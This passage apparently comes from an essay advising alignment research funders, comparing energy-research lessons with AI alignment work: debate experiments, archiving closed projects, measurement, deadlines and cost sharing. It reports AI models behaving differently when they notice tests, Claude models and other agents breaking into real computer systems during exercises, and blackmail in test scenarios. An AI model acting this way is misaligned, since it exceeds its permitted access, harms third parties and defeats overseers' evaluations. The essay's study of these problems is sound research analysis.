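The agenda revived because language models became good enough to debate and researchers found an approach to the obfuscation problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a version of debate in 2023 that limits how much computing the honest debater needs. In 2025 they proposed another, in which one AI breaks a problem into smaller claims and a second AI gives each claim a probability, so the second AI does not have to find the exact flaw. They proved that honesty wins if the answer does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Nobody knows how often real arguments meet that condition. Irving had by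 then taken the idea to the UK AI Security Institute, whose alignment team made it a main line of work.

The later experiments went better than the earlier ones:

- Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate about a story that the judge had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong.
- Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges 76%, compared with 48%.
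- Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, tried a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, it helped when the debaters could see information that the judge could not, and gave mixed results otherwise.
- Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates and found that judges became more accurate. Training a single adviser to be persuasive did not have this effect.

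The first obstacle has clearly eased, since models can now debate. Progress on the second has been only theoretical. In most of the successful experiments, the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and quotations are easy to check, so a dishonest debater had little room to hide a flaw in a long argument. An experiment could test the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano recorded by giving the dishonest debater every chance to hide such a flaw, on problems where the honest debater cannot find it. This would cost far less than scaling up debate in general, and researchers could repeat it with each new generation of models.

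Debate was unusually easy to reopen because its inventors kept working in the field and Barnes and Christiano had written a precise account of the problem, so the theorists who returned to it knew what they had to solve. The null results of 2022 also helped, because researchers could compare the set-up of those experiments with that of later ones and see that it probably matters whether the judge can read the text and how long the debate lasts.

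### What a closing alignment project should keep

Alignment projects have few physical materials, but software and models decay too. Code stops running when the libraries it depends on change, and AI companies retire old models, after which nobody outside can repeat an experiment on them. A closing project should keep:

- **The obstacle.** One page on what stopped the work, how the team measured it, and what result would justify trying again.
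- **The code**, together with the exact versions of everything it needs to run, and a short script that reproduces the main result.
- **The data**, including prompts, full transcripts and each human judge's answers, not only the averages.
- **The models.** The team should save the weights of any model it trained, and note the exact version of any model it rented. If a company may retire that model, the team should save its raw outputs and ask whether the company will keep a copy for researchers.
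- **Negative results**, including approaches that the team abandoned after a few days, with a sentence on why.
- **Names** of two or three people who have agreed to answer questions, and an address that will still work after they change jobs.

Some of this, such as working methods for getting round a model's safeguards, should not be public, so the team also needs to decide who holds the restricted copy and who can approve access to it.

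The funder can hold back a small part of the final payment until someone outside the project has rerun the main result from the archive alone. The rerun takes a day or two if the team is still around to fix what is missing. AI agents can now do much of this work, which makes it cheaper to check an archive when a project closes and to retry the old experiment whenever a much better model comes out.

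## Checking whether an energy lesson applies to alignment

Lessons from energy research depend on conditions that alignment research does not entirely share. Pilot plants were worth building partly because they could show whether a process worked, and partly because waiting a few years to find out usually did little harm. Before funding small alignment experiments for the same reasons, a funder needs to know whether they would be as informative and whether there is time to run them.

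So before borrowing a lesson, a funder can write down why it held in energy and ask whether that reason survives five differences between the two fields. The table does this for four lessons:

- **Timing:** run a small test before scaling up.
- **Cost:** don't reject an untested idea just because early estimates make it look expensive, and redo the estimate when its main input gets cheaper.
- **Reopening:** record what stopped the work, and try again when that changes.
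- **Diversification:** spread money across approaches that rest on different assumptions.

| Difference | Timing | Cost | Reopening | Diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed measure of success | Weakens | Strengthens | Weakens | Strengthens |
| Unknown deadline | Reverses for slow work | Weakens | Weakens | Strengthens for work that can finish in time |
| Some failures may be permanent | Weakens | Strengthens | Reverses if the trigger is the disaster itself | Strengthens |
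| Some successes make AI more capable | Strengthens | Weakens | Weakens | Little effect |
| AI companies are the main users | Strengthens for work they will do anyway | Weakens | Weakens | Strengthens |

### No agreed measure of success

British engineers and officials argued bitterly about the cost of wave power, but they agreed that it should be measured in pence per kWh. Alignment researchers have no such measure. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, by a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, points out that people who design model architectures or make AI systems run faster can tell whether their work is succeeding, while alignment researchers mostly can't. As a result, alignment researchers argue about whether work on debate or interpretability is succeeding, and they defer to a small group of senior people.

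Existing alignment tests can mislead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and that one outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment for that reason. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in tests but did so more often once researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to noticing tests.

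Tests can also leave out a situation entirely. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. When researchers later built one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

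Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, thinks measurement is good enough to guide a lot of work. *Alignment is not solved* describes automated auditing, in which one AI tries to make another misbehave and a third grades the result. By this measure, Claude models improved a great deal in six months of 2025. Leike also reports that removing one dataset from training made a model both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so he doesn't think test awareness explains most of the improvement. But he wrote this before Anthropic found the incidents, and he accepts that current methods may not work once people can no longer follow what a model is doing.

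The evidence is better for narrow, well-defined failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattering users. The researchers scored each method on several tests, then on one the agents had not seen. The best methods beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods tuned on only one test did not generalise. Most of the models were small, so the increase in size is modest compared with the step to systems smarter than people.

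A funder can treat alignment projects differently according to how well experiments can test their results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes research that experiments or formal proofs can check from conceptual research, which relies mostly on thinking the question through. The energy lessons about pilots and milestones apply fairly well to research that can be checked in these ways, but poorly to conceptual research.

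For the second kind, a small test is less reliable and therefore much less useful. Shelved ideas are harder to reopen because few teams can state the obstacle as a number, as the algae researchers could with pond yields. Cost becomes an even weaker reason for rejection, since a funder can estimate what a method costs but not how much it would improve safety. A funder who can't tell which approach is working best also has reason to fund several for longer.

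Inventing a measure is also risky, because a funder who adopted a single one would probably come to favour the agendas that happen to fit it. A critic of the Anthropic essay replied that major scientific advances bring new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones.

### An unknown deadline

Solar panels took decades to become cheap and were still useful when they did. An alignment method that is ready only after companies have released the systems it was designed for could be much less useful.

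Many people plan to leave the hardest alignment problems to AI systems. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, supports this plan but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that people still need to work on those problems themselves. Automation will probably be gradual, so people will still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arise. Researchers who have never tried to solve a problem also can't judge an AI's attempt at it. And if companies are racing each other, the AI may not have time to finish.

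The deadline could move, however. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, partly to give safety research more time. But rivals would have to agree to it, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) still treats such a slowdown as hypothetical.

There may also be no single deadline. Leike expects AI systems to take over alignment research through many small improvements, with developers updating their safeguards at each step. A method that came too late for one model would then be in time for the next, unless the first had done irreparable damage.

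A deadline affects whether a funder should try approaches one at a time or all at once. Suppose two approaches cost $10 million each, and each has an independent 50% chance of working. Without a deadline, the funder can try one and pay for the other only if the first fails. This gives a 75% chance of success at an average cost of $15 million. If there is time for only one attempt, the chance falls to 50%. Running both at once brings it back to 75% but costs $20 million. A deadline therefore makes it more valuable to fund different approaches at once, but only those that can produce something in time.

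In alignment, work that can't be hurried, such as training researchers, has to start before anyone has tested much, which is the opposite of the energy advice. Shelved ideas also need checking more often than in energy, where officials set aside algae research for more than a decade.

Waiting for costs to fall is also riskier in alignment than in energy, though alignment research costs are falling fast. Chen and colleagues estimate that their AI researchers cost about $4 an hour in usage fees, not counting the computing needed to train the models, compared with $150 for human researchers.

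### Failures that may be permanent

Nobody lost their electricity when the British wave programme failed, but some people fear that an AI system beyond human control could do irreversible harm.

An energy policy researcher writing in *Resources* compares AI risk with climate change, where the damage could also be global and irreversible. The comparison draws on the economist Martin Weitzman, who had recommended staged spending on coal liquids and later argued that even an unlikely climate catastrophe can justify strong action. The one big difference the researcher sees is that the worst AI risks might arrive within years instead of decades.

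Others doubt that the danger is of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to notice and correct mistakes. The 2026 incidents give this view some support, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to escape oversight.

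Even some worried researchers have become less worried about particular dangers. Hubinger once gave a 5–10% chance that training a model only to predict text would produce a catastrophically misaligned one, and now says 1–5%. He still worries most about models that companies train to pursue goals in the world over long periods. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from this kind of training at 20–25%, and he thinks developers have done too little of it to test whether he is right.

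A funder who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can ignore this difference and apply the energy lessons with fewer changes. A funder who takes the risk seriously should still be careful when using it to judge grants, because a large enough disaster can seem to justify any of them, just as a large enough prize can seem to justify cold fusion research. Almost every alignment proposal can claim to help prevent the same disaster, so its size is a reason for a larger total budget but a poor way to choose between proposals.

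It is also uncertain how much a larger budget would help. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks risk depends heavily on how hard people try. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he believes that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. This is one person's judgement, but a funder who accepted it would tolerate much higher costs per project than an energy agency.

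Some alignment failures could be permanent, which matters most when deciding when to reopen shelved research. Officials brought back several energy ideas after a shock, such as a jump in the price of oil. An alignment funder can't wait for a shock if it would be the disaster the research was meant to prevent. The record of a shelved project should therefore name an earlier warning, such as a near miss or a test result, that would justify trying again. The 2026 incidents would reasonably justify reopening work on models that reason their way past evidence of real harm.

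### Successes that make AI more capable

Some alignment work also makes models more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and then helped companies make chatbots that people pay for. If such work speeds up the development of more powerful AI, it leaves everyone less time to prepare for it.

The loss can be large compared with the work a project takes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year. If a new method made powerful AI arrive a month earlier, a field of that size would have 50 fewer person-years for research before it arrived. A team of three working for two years uses only six. Few projects could plausibly move the date by a month, given how much companies spend on improving models, but even one day would mean losing about 1.6 person-years.

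The same overlap makes progress on safety hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests with general ability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the tests rose with ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A team can therefore report a better safety score just by making its model more capable.

The link between alignment and capabilities may partly be good news. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Companies are also more likely to adopt a safety method that improves their products. In energy research, too, success could increase risk. President Carter opposed the Clinch River reactor partly because a successful breeder would have put more plutonium into circulation.

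A funder can mostly separate safety gains from gains in general ability by measuring both. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at general tasks. A funder could ask for the same scores and also use them to credit a team only for safety gains larger than the model's gain in ability would predict. A small test is a good place to do this, which strengthens the case for running one before scaling up.

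An ordinary cost estimate leaves out the time that alignment work loses if a method speeds up AI progress, so a funder may be right to reject even a cheap method. Publishing results can also speed up AI progress, so a funder shouldn't automatically publish everything when a project closes. These points give little guidance on how many approaches to back.

### Companies as users and employers

The US government developed window coatings and lamp ballasts for thousands of builders and millions of households. But only a handful of companies can apply an alignment method to the most advanced models, and those companies employ many of the people who develop such methods. Safety is a small part of the companies' work. Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people focused on it might fit on one transatlantic flight.

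Outsiders often can't test their ideas on the systems that matter most. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts to let independent evaluators work inside an AI company. In March 2026, one person from the non-profit METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. At OpenAI, staff from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site to investigate an incident in which agents broke into another company's systems. They could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The heads of both companies have since promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

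Outside money is also becoming less separate from the companies. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, 2026). Bradley Olson expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charities (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). People also move from funders to the companies, as Joe Carlsmith did when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

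Alignment research benefits from being close to the people who use its results. Leike reports that a few additions to training nearly eliminated one type of misbehaviour, which had included blackmail in test scenarios, in every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Few energy programmes could put a result into use so quickly. Researchers who move from a grant to a company's safety team also usually continue doing alignment research.

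The main consequence for an outside funder is that it should leave AI companies the work they will do anyway, much as Britain let Danish firms pay for early wind turbines, and start early on work they are likely to neglect. Independent checks are one example, because a company has little reason to pay for a result that embarrasses it. Funding a variety of work then matters more, because the outside funder's job is to fill the gaps.

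How slow or expensive a method is to use matters more in alignment than it did in energy. Governments could subsidise solar power until it became cheap, but a company that finds a safeguard too slow or expensive can choose not to use it, unless the law requires it. Reopening a dropped idea is also harder, because the company that dropped it may be the only one that knows why.

### Applying the test to cost sharing

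In the United States, private partners must pay at least half the cost of an energy demonstration. Their willingness to pay is also evidence that the technology is worth having.

At first, cost-sharing looks even more useful for alignment than for energy. Alignment research has no target price, so a company's willingness to pay could show which methods it finds practical. Negotiating a shared budget probably takes weeks or months, not years.

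The other differences between energy and alignment count against sharing costs with companies. A company would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will pay less for a method than the method is worth to the public. It will pay most readily for methods that also improve its products, which are the ones most likely to speed up AI development. An independent check also loses much of its independence if the company pays half the cost.

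So for an outside alignment funder, the energy rule nearly reverses. If a company would willingly pay half the cost of a project, it would often pay all of it, and the outside money could do more elsewhere. The funder should instead ask companies for access to their newest models, computing power and a staff member who can answer questions, on terms that leave the researchers free to publish their findings.
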